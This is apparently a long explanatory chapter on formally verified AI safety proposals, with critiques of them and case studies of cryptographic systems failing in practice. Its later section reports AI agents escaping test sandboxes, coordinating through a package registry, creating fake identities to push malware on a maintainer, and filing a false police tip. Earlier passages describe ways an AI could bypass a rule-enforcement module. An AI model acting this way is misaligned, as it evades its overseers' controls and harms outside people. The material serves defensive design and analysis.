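A zero-knowledge proof or an attested chip can show that the approved model produced an order, but stopping a harmful order requires another mechanism. Two proposals combine cryptography with formal rules to provide one, even for AI systems far more capable than a purchasing agent. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that powerful machines act only on instructions that come with a mathematical proof of safety. *Governable AI* puts a small rule-checking program between an AI system and the device it controls, and offers a formal proof that only acceptable commands get through.

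### Code that carries its own proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a stated specification. Suppose the specification for the agent's payment program is that the day's total never exceeds $1,000. An AI system that nobody trusts submits a program that pays min(*p*, 1000 − *s*), where *p* is the requested amount and *s* is the amount already spent. Its proof has two lines:

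min(*p*, 1000 − *s*) ≤ 1000 − *s*

*s* + min(*p*, 1000 − *s*) ≤ 1000

The first line holds because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. The second follows from adding *s* to both sides. The company's computer checks both lines and then runs the program. Nobody at the company has to read the program or trust its author, but somebody has to read the specification carefully, because a program that never pays anyone would also meet it.

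Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is about 300 lines of code. Under their plan, AI systems may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people control the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably compliant hardware" would run only code that comes with a valid proof. A provable contract extends a smart contract to physical actions. Secure hardware checks that an action meets formal rules before a drone, a robot or a chip factory carries it out. A meta-contract limits how people can create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a top-level meta-contract that encodes basic human values.

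They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each demand a proof of safety, so the group would fail if even one of these checks worked. Chips could also need a steady supply of expiring cryptographic tokens, which would let a regulator shut down AI systems by withholding them. (FlexHEG is a more detailed design for hardware of this general kind.)

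Tegmark and Omohundro want neural networks to discover useful methods and other AI systems to rewrite those methods as ordinary programs, which are easier to verify. They don't expect anyone to prove a large language model itself safe. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a toy example in which a network learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

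In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Reading invoices and answering suppliers' emails are probably among those tasks, so the purchasing agent would still need a language model that nobody can verify.

### What "provably impossible" means

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI system is, it "can't do what's provably impossible", and that proof is the only way to control such a system. They base the second claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find.

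This is correct in principle, but even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the shortest proof that a system is safe may be too long for anyone to find. Likewise, an unsafe system may have a flaw that no attacker can find in practice. The theorem is a reason to use proofs where they are available, but it doesn't show that every system without one will fail.

A proof also covers only a mathematical description of the machine. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. Someone might prove from the circuit diagram that a program can't change a memory cell, but the program can disturb that cell electrically by rapidly changing the cells on either side. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, suggests that AI systems could write code that provably avoids the dangerous access patterns. That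 could work for Rowhammer because engineers already know about it, but a proof can't exclude a physical effect that is missing from the description it relies on.

### The proof in *Governable AI*

The main example in *Governable AI* is a self-driving car. The AI system can control the steering and brakes only by sending commands to a rule enforcement module, which passes on acceptable commands and replaces all others with safe ones. People sign the module and its rules on offline machines, using keys that never leave a hardware token. The adversary is an AI system with "infinite intelligence", full knowledge of the source code and the goal of causing a catastrophe.

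| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI system and the controlled device are on physically separate machines |
| H2 | The AI system attacks only through software and networks |
| H3 | People can write rules that, if fully enforced, make every resulting command acceptable |
| CT1 | Each public key matches exactly one private key |
| CT2 | Checking a signature with the matching public key gives back exactly the data that somebody signed |
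| CT3 | Two different inputs never have the same hash |
| L1 and L2 | The module and the signing software do exactly what their specifications say |
| L3 and L4 | The controller checks signatures before it loads the module or the rules |

In the proof below, *M* is the module that people approved and *M′* is the one that the controller actually loads. *Q* and *Q′* are the approved and loaded rules.

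1. The controller checks the signature on *M* and gets H(*M*), by CT2. It loads *M′* only if H(*M′*) is the same. By CT3, *M′* = *M*.
2. The same argument shows that *Q′* = *Q*.
3. By L1, if the AI system sends command *c* when the device is in state *s*, the module outputs rectify(*c*, *Q*, *s*), which is either *c* or its replacement.
4. By H3, rectify(*c*, *Q*, *s*) is acceptable for every *c* and *s*. So the output is acceptable whatever the AI system sends.

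### Testing the premises

CT3 is false as stated. There are 2²⁵⁷ different files of 257 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit hashes, so some of these files must share a hash. A sound hash function only makes files that share a hash impractical to find, so the proof can show at most that the AI system can't feasibly load a false module. Whether that is true depends on the hash function and the system's computing power.

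CT2 has a more serious problem. It fits a simple form of RSA, but Ed25519 and ECDSA, which the paper also names as suitable schemes, report only whether a signature is valid. CT2 also implies that a signature made with the wrong key won't give back the data that somebody signed. It doesn't say that such a signature can't give back the hash of something else, such as a malicious module. Step 1 needs the stronger assumption that nobody without the private key can forge a valid signature on a new message. The paper mentions this standard definition in its informal analysis but leaves it out of the proof. (CT1, as printed, also makes every private key match every public key, though changing "if and only if" to "only if" would fix that.)

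These faults can be repaired. With unforgeable signatures and a sound hash function, steps 1 and 2 become much like the reduction for signed hashes described at the start. But both properties are hardness assumptions, and an adversary with "infinite intelligence" would know the best attack on each. The paper argues that even this adversary must try every key, and calculates that eight billion people with a 128-core processor each would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to find a 256-bit key. However, the best attacks on public-key schemes don't try every key, and none of the three schemes the paper names is post-quantum. SLH-DSA would be a safer choice.

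A signature check at loading time shows that nobody has altered a program, but not that the program is free of flaws. According to the paper, the module should be small enough to verify completely, but the prototype runs it on Linux, which is far larger. The adversary is assumed to know every vulnerability in Linux. If one of those vulnerabilities let the AI system take over the controller after a normal start, every signature would still be valid.

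The argument depends mostly on H3, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The cryptography shows only that the loaded rules are the ones people signed. The paper doesn't analyze whether those rules are complete and leaves that question to governance experts. If doing nothing is always acceptable, H3 is easy to satisfy, because the rules can block every action. Blocking a payment is usually safe, but a car at high speed can crash if its controller does nothing, so its rules must provide a good replacement action in every situation.

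The rules can also use only the information in *s*. Suppose two $400 invoices arrive from the same supplier's account, one genuine and the other from a thief who has taken over the account. If the module receives identical data for both, it must treat them identically, so H3 holds only if the rules refuse both. The module's decision logic also can't store anything, so another component has to supply the running total for a daily cap.

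Finally, step 4 covers only the module's output, so the paper argues separately that the AI system can't bypass the module, because the operating system gives only the module access to the device's controls. In a test, the operating system blocked another program that tried to open them. H2 excludes physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the AI system's output directly to the controls. A purchasing agent could bypass the module more easily by emailing an employee to ask for a payment.

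The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini to plan routes on small grid maps. Without the module, the model succeeded on 90 percent of 3 × 3 maps and 10 percent of 7 × 7 maps. It succeeded every time when the module rejected illegal moves and let it try again. But the maps marked every blocked square, which made a complete rule easy to write. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether H3 holds outside a grid.

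### Can anyone specify safety in the physical world?

Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro mostly argue that proofs about code don't cover the physical world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) compares their plan with the Perseverance Mars mission, whose engineers formally verified parts of the lander's software. The verification covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. The paper cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

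A DNA synthesiser that requires a proof of safety would be much harder to build. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need detailed starting data, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

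A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals include a narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This goal is far easier to specify, because the machine can compare each order with a list of known sequences. But a new virus wouldn't be on the list. In their example, Tegmark and Omohundro also call for designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's criticism of that claim is fair.

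Even if a proof is correct, the actual machine may differ from the one the proof describes. Dickson notes that a buyer would have to check the machine's circuits for back doors and manufacturing defects. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors and formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, presents a broader framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI system's outputs against both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world.

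Ammann, another co-author, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the model must be sound but need not be exact. Suppose the agent pays in euros, and the company is sure that a euro will cost between $1.00 and $1.30. A limit of €769 then keeps spending under $1,000 across that range, even though nobody knows the exact rate. If the euro rose to $1.40, the agent could spend about $1,077. Ammann therefore adds a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a more cautious system if they disagree. In this example, it would stop payments once the rate passed $1.30.

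She also says that the guarantee may be a bound on a probability, such as at most a 1 percent chance of failure, and may cover only a short period before the system must pass another check. This answers Dickson's complaint that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Such a guarantee works when people know a range that contains the truth, as they often do for temperatures and prices. A reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would find such a range for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The purchasing agent would need a rule against exploiting human psychology because it writes to people every day.

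### Starting with problems that people can specify

Tegmark and Omohundro advise researchers to start with easier specifications instead of waiting for a formal definition of harm. One example is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They say that such specifications would already make AI much safer. This is the most convincing part of their proposal, although a computer could meet that specification and still admit a thief with a stolen password.

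AI has made this kind of work more practical. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct in 96 percent of cases, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When people supplied only a specification, the AI wrote both the code and a successful proof in 82 percent of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A low success rate is tolerable because the checker rejects every failure. If attempts were independent, at least one of five tries at 27 percent would succeed about 79 percent of the time, though some tasks probably fail on every try. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal.

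By October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis that passed Lean's checks. Finding proofs is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but the specification remains one. Omohundro hopes that AI will translate ordinary rules into formal ones, and reports that the formal version is usually four to ten times as long. A 50-page regulation would become 200 to 500 pages of formal text, and somebody would have to confirm that it still meant the same thing.

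### Contracts in place of liability

Omohundro's later essay argues that provable contracts should do much of what liability law does now, which is to let victims sue a company for the harm its product causes. He expects liability law to fail for very capable AI systems. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify such a model and use it anonymously. An AI system that breaks into computers could also erase the audit records that a court would need. He also rejects relying on human approval, because people are slow and an AI system could bribe or blackmail them.

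Omohundro would instead put a provable contract between the AI system and whatever it acts on. The system would submit each action with a proof that it obeys the contract, and the contract would carry out the action only if the proof was valid. It wouldn't matter who had built the system or whether it could be sued. He acknowledges that the hardware that checks the proofs must be secure, and that lawmakers would have to integrate such contracts with existing law.

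He is right that preventing an anonymous attack is better than suing an unknown attacker. But a provable contract can block only what someone described beforehand. Liability would still be needed for everything else, at least where victims can identify the company responsible. A court can decide after an accident whether that company took reasonable care, even if nobody had listed the mistake in advance.

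### Assembling the spending agent

The company can build a modest version of these proposals with existing tools. The agent runs on its own machine and reaches files, email and money only through a second machine, the gateway, which acts as the rule enforcement module. The gateway holds the payment key. Any change to the gateway's rules needs three of five signatures, including the auditor's. A smart contract holds enough money for two or three days.

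Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier $400. The gateway checks the request and writes it to the log, and at least four of five witnesses sign the new root. The gateway then sends the contract the payment request, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures. The contract checks them, adds the $400 to the last 24 hours' payments, and pays only if the total is at most $1,000.

Every row of the table except the last also assumes sound hashes and signatures.

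| Rule | Component that enforces it | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No more than $1,000 leaves in any 24 hours | The smart contract, with a machine-checked proof of this limit | Less than a third of the blockchain's validators are dishonest, and the agent has no other money |
| Only approved suppliers receive money | The smart contract, using a list of accounts | The people who sign the list have checked who owns each account |
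| Every payment is in the log | The smart contract, which demands an inclusion proof and four witness signatures | At most two of the five witnesses are corrupt |
| The agent opens only permitted files | The gateway | The gateway has no exploitable flaw, and no copies are within the agent's reach elsewhere |
| Nothing in confidential files influences messages to suppliers | The gateway, by the broader rule of blocking all messages once the agent has opened such a file | The agent has no other connection and carries no memory into later sessions |
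| Only the approved model places orders above $500 | The gateway, which checks a zero-knowledge proof | The auditor has linked the right weights to the commitment, and the proof covers the whole prompt |
| The agent buys only what the company needs | None | Somebody would first have to define "needs" in data that a machine can read |

Obfuscation is still too slow for this design. The company can use post-quantum signatures for the log and the gateway's rules, but it probably can't use them on the blockchain. An attacker with a large quantum computer could therefore forge the approvals for the contract's list and add a false supplier.

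The rule about need is the first that no component can express. The company could replace it with a rule that the agent may order paper only when fewer than 20 boxes remain. The gateway can enforce that rule if the stock count is reliable, but the rule would block a sensible order before a busy month and allow an order for paper that doesn't fit the printers. A manager could approve each order instead, but that brings back the delays and mistakes of human review. Without a manager's approval, an agent that bought only useless supplies could obey every enforceable rule in the table and waste $365,000 a year.

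## Why do systems built on sound cryptography still get broken?

The design for the spending agent relies on a gateway, a log, five witnesses and a smart contract, all running on ordinary computers. The security proof for a signature scheme covers an attacker who sees signatures on messages of their choice and then tries to forge a signature on a new message. A real attacker can also time the computer as it signs, copy the key from a backup or replace the signing program. Allen and colleagues describe a trusted computer as one meant to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed) program does what it is told". That guarantee doesn't help if the program is badly constructed or an attacker is giving the orders.

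Stronger cryptography does little to prevent such failures. Suppose a gateway can fail in six such ways, each independent and with a 2 percent chance per year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. Replacing a 128-bit signature scheme with a 256-bit one would not change that.

### Faulty randomness and leaky timing

A secret key has to be unpredictable. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed some code from its copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged it. That code supplied nearly all the randomness for new keys. Without it, almost the only thing that varied was the identification number Linux gives each running program, which had 32,767 possible values. Debian and systems based on it, such as Ubuntu, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and length on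 a given kind of processor. RSA itself was as hard to break as before, but an attacker trying 1,000 keys a second could try them all in 33 seconds. Nobody reported the flaw until May 2008.

KyberSlash, which researchers disclosed in December 2023, is a timing flaw in software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. The last step of decryption rounds each number to a 0 or a 1, as in the toy example earlier. The official sample code did this by dividing by 3,329, and several libraries had copied that code. Some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, and the numbers being divided depended on the secret key. By timing many decryptions on two common small processors, the researchers recovered complete keys, in minutes for one variant of the flaw and a few hours for another.

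The repaired program multiplies by 80,635 instead of dividing by 3,329, then drops the last 28 binary digits. The rounded result is the same because 2²⁸ divided by 3,329 is about 80,635.5, and multiplication normally takes the same time for all numbers. ML-KEM's security proof did not need to change, because it does not cover attackers who measure how long the program takes to run.

### A stolen signing key

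In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to China had obtained a key the company used to sign login tokens, which prove to a mail server that a user has already logged in. The hackers used the key to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in 2021. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's software also accepted its signatures for corporate and government accounts. Every forged token carried a valid signature, so a post-quantum scheme would have made no difference. The software should have checked when the key expired and which accounts it covered. Microsoft never established how the hackers obtained the key.

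State Department staff discovered the intrusion because they had paid extra for detailed mail logs and set up an alert for unusual access. Those logs served the same purpose as the payment service's receipts in the earlier audit.

### Poisoned updates and dependencies

In 2020 attackers added a back door to network-management software made by SolarWinds. They broke into the company's build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and inserted their code there. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, so the signature was genuine and correctly identified SolarWinds as the source. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went on to break into nine US federal agencies and roughly 100 companies.

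Programs also depend on code written by outsiders. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that the Bybit thieves went through a free software product that the exchange used to protect customers' deposits.

An AI model has attempted this kind of attack too. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports on a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model created fake identities and pressed a real person, who maintained a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to accept malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to divert the model, even after telling it that the developers were real. Signed code offers little protection here, because a maintainer who has been fooled will sign the malware too.

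### The Binance theft

The $6.3 billion theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 is the largest known cryptocurrency theft. ITPro's *The Binance hack explained* describes how Binance first suggested that the theft may have started with a single engineer's laptop, but soon revised that account. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the longer report that the exchange published on 3 November.

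In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and gave him a coding test that contained malware. The company's security software missed it, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs withdrawals.

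Excessive permissions made the damage far worse. Since May 2025, the owner of an Ethereum account has been able to authorise a program to move its money without signing each transfer. The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit* reports that the thieves obtained a valid signature for such an authorisation from one Binance wallet. Three and a half minutes later, their program moved about $2.5 billion, including more than 60 kinds of token, in one transaction.

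The authorisation moved no money, so a rule that limited only the amount of each signed payment would have let it through. Binance's emergency shutdown did not cancel the authorisation, because it was stored on Ethereum and not on Binance's computers. Customers' deposits kept arriving in the wallet, and the thieves used the authorisation to take about $3.6 billion in all.

Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked, according to Geo News' *One hacked laptop, $6.3 billion gone* (2026). Jayant Dave of the security company Check Point said in London Loves Business' *‘$6.3 billion gone’: Binance hit by biggest crypto hack in history* that the attackers "took over the system that tells the keys what to sign". TRM Labs found that the attackers had tested their methods with smaller transactions for at least 36 hours beforehand, which gave some warning.

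By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean actors, which North Korea denies. Most of the technical account still comes from Binance. Binance has since hired three outside firms to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

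### AI agents that left their tests

AI developers usually test agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no route to outside systems. In 2026, four developers acknowledged that agents under test had reached real systems outside the sandbox. The table combines accounts from Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* and Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI fuori controllo, cosa sapere prima di usarli*.

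| Developer | Who disclosed it | Outside systems affected | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit | Hugging Face, an AI development platform, where agents ran code on 41 production workers; OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations of possible effects | About 700 agents took part and worked around their restrictions |
| Google | Google | Three companies | A configuration error gave a model internet access |
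| Anthropic | Anthropic | Three companies | Misconfigured tests; in one case a fictional target shared its name with a real company's domain |
| Meta | The news site The Information; Meta confirmed it | One company | An outside testing firm's configuration error |

The full number of incidents is uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a figure that may include cases that were not break-ins. Some known cases were minor. OpenAI's agents read public information on US government websites, and Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that a small Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam.

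None of these accounts describes an agent breaking an encryption scheme or forging a signature, so stronger algorithms would probably have prevented none of the incidents. Wider use of existing cryptography might have stopped a few. Google's model guessed the credentials for some systems, which it could not have done with a key held in a hardware token. OpenAI's agents used credentials that others had left exposed, which would have been less useful if they had expired within minutes. But Meta's model exploited a software flaw in an outside service, and the false tip went through a form open to everyone.

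Signed records could help more with identifying who was responsible. The research group Transluce found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. If every AI laboratory sent its agents' traffic through a gateway that logged each connection, and published the log's roots, investigators could check whether an attempt had come from a particular laboratory. An agent that bypassed the gateway would not appear in the log.

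Industry critics told the Associated Press that many of these events were ordinary security lapses. That seems right for the misconfigured tests, though the same error would have done little harm a few years earlier, when the program being tested couldn't have broken into anything. Testers can guard against simple errors by having a harmless program try to reach the internet before each test, and starting the test only if that attempt fails. This would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had permission to reach an internal package registry and used it as a message board while they looked for ways out.

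### What AI models find in software

AI models now find many implementation flaws, including in cryptographic libraries. OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026 fixed 12 flaws, all found by AISLE, a company that searches code with AI. Some of the faulty code dated from the 1990s. AISLE says its system also wrote the fixes that OpenSSL adopted for five of the 12 flaws.

AI has been used on the Firefox browser both to develop attacks and to find flaws for repair. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them highly severe. Anthropic tested whether the model could turn flaws into working attacks, and the model produced only two in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 181 in a similar test. The test left out some of Firefox's normal protections, so not all of these attacks would have worked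 against ordinary users. Mythos also found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

Anthropic reported that Mythos had also found weaknesses in widely used code for TLS, SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers) and AES-GCM (a common way of using AES). These were programming errors rather than flaws in the schemes themselves. They still matter to an overseer because such errors can let an attacker forge a certificate or read encrypted traffic.

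When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Large projects such as Firefox have automatic updates and paid staff to do this work. A device that nobody has updated since 2019 has neither, so finding its flaws is likely to help attackers more than its owner.

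### Verified code and the code around it

The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program can access. The original proof, completed in 2009, covered about 7,500 lines of C and took about 200,000 lines of machine-checked proof, or about 27 for each line of code. Testing had already found 16 defects, and the work on the proof found another 144.

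A small verified kernel can limit the damage from flaws in other software. In a US military research programme, seL4 divided an unmanned helicopter's computer into compartments. The programme's hackers were given full control of one compartment and could crash it, but they couldn't reach the flight controls. In the spending agent's gateway, seL4 could keep a flaw in the email program from exposing the payment key.

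| System | Lines with a proof | Trusted without that proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | About 7,500 of C | About 1,200 lines of start-up code, 600 of assembler, the compiler and the processor |
| Hash functions added to Python in 2025 | About 15,000 of C | The rest of Python, the compiler and the operating system |
| An imagined 1,000-line rule checker on Linux | 1,000 | Up to about 40 million lines of Linux, the compiler and the processor |

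Any one machine uses only part of Linux, but even a tenth of it is 4,000 times the size of the imagined rule checker. Verifying all of Linux at seL4's ratio of proof to code would take more than a billion lines of proof. The Dafny and Lean results described earlier suggest that AI may make such proofs less work to write.

Verification doesn't automatically cover timing. The seL4 proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing, although some verified cryptographic libraries come with proofs that secrets can't affect which instructions run or which memory the program reads. One of the groups that discovered KyberSlash came across the flaw while working on a verified version of Kyber.

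Errors can also remain where verified code depends on unverified code. In November 2025 an engineer reported that libcrux, a partly verified library, computed wrong results on some ARM processors. The fault, in an unverified substitute for one processor instruction, affected the library's ML-KEM and ML-DSA code.

### Keys in hardware, reproducible builds and inventories

A hardware security module is a device that creates a signing key and signs with it but never releases it. Microsoft's key would have been much harder to copy if it had been kept in one. A module would not have protected Binance if its keys never leaked, as the exchange believes, because the attackers only had to send requests to the signing service. To prevent that, the device must also check what it is signing. The agent's payment device could sign payments of up to $1,000 to approved suppliers and refuse everything else,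 including authorisations for other programs. Binance has since introduced stricter rules for authorisations and an emergency procedure for revoking them, according to The Straits Times.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, so independent builders can compare hashes. If an outside firm had rebuilt SolarWinds' update from the clean source code, the hash of the firm's file would have differed from the hash of the version sent to customers.

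Reproducible builds don't help if the source code itself is malicious. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, put a back door in its released source package after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Anyone who rebuilt that package would have reproduced the back door. A Microsoft engineer found it after noticing that logins to a test computer took about half a second longer than usual. By then the compromised release had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test releases.

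An inventory of cryptography, sometimes called a cryptographic bill of materials, lists every key, certificate and algorithm an organisation uses. It helps because an organisation can't replace a scheme in places it has forgotten, though an inventory alone prevents no attack. An inventory with expiry dates might also have flagged Microsoft's key from 2016. Inventories have to include suppliers' products, and Infosecurity Magazine describes Cloudflare surveying its suppliers for this reason. One consultant told the magazine that even financial organisations, which he considers the most advanced in migrating to post-quantum cryptography, don't yet require it from their suppliers.

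### Patches take weeks and new schemes take decades

Maintainers repaired KyberSlash in major libraries within weeks, but replacing keys and updating installed products takes longer. After the Debian flaw became public, Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30 percent of the 751 were still using them, although fixed software had been available since the flaw became public.

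Replacing a whole scheme is slower still, and some past transitions have taken longer than the 10 to 20 years mentioned earlier. NIST adopted AES in 2001 but allowed new encryption with its predecessor, triple DES, until the end of 2023. Researchers published the first serious attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST's deadline for abandoning it completely is the end of 2030. A 10-to-20-year transition starting from the post-quantum standards of August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the US target of 2035 would require nearly the fastest pace in that range.

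Hardware causes much of the delay. The NSA warns that organisations which buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement", according to Matishak and Martin. Suppliers also have little reason to hurry if customers don't ask for that protection. To change this, France's cybersecurity agency will refuse from 2027 to evaluate products without quantum-safe encryption for its approval scheme. The scheme currently covers about 90 products and services.

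Changes can go much faster when a few organisations control both ends of a connection, as the rapid spread of post-quantum encryption in Cloudflare's traffic shows. The overseer of a spending agent controls only some of the systems that have to change. If somebody published a practical attack on the agent's signature scheme, the company might update its gateway in two weeks, but the five witnesses might take three months and the payment service two years. The company has no say over when the blockchain changes. A forger needs only one party that still accepts the old signatures, so the agent remains exposed until the slowest of them has switched.

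The overseer therefore needs protection during the replacement. She could have the company cut the daily limit from $1,000 to $100, keep only one day's money in the contract and confirm each payment by telephone. She also needs a way to revoke every permission the agent holds, wherever it is stored, without relying on the broken scheme. The company could rehearse the replacement and the revocation once a year by moving a test agent to a spare signature scheme and cancelling all its permissions. The rehearsal would reveal forgotten keys and show how long each party takes.
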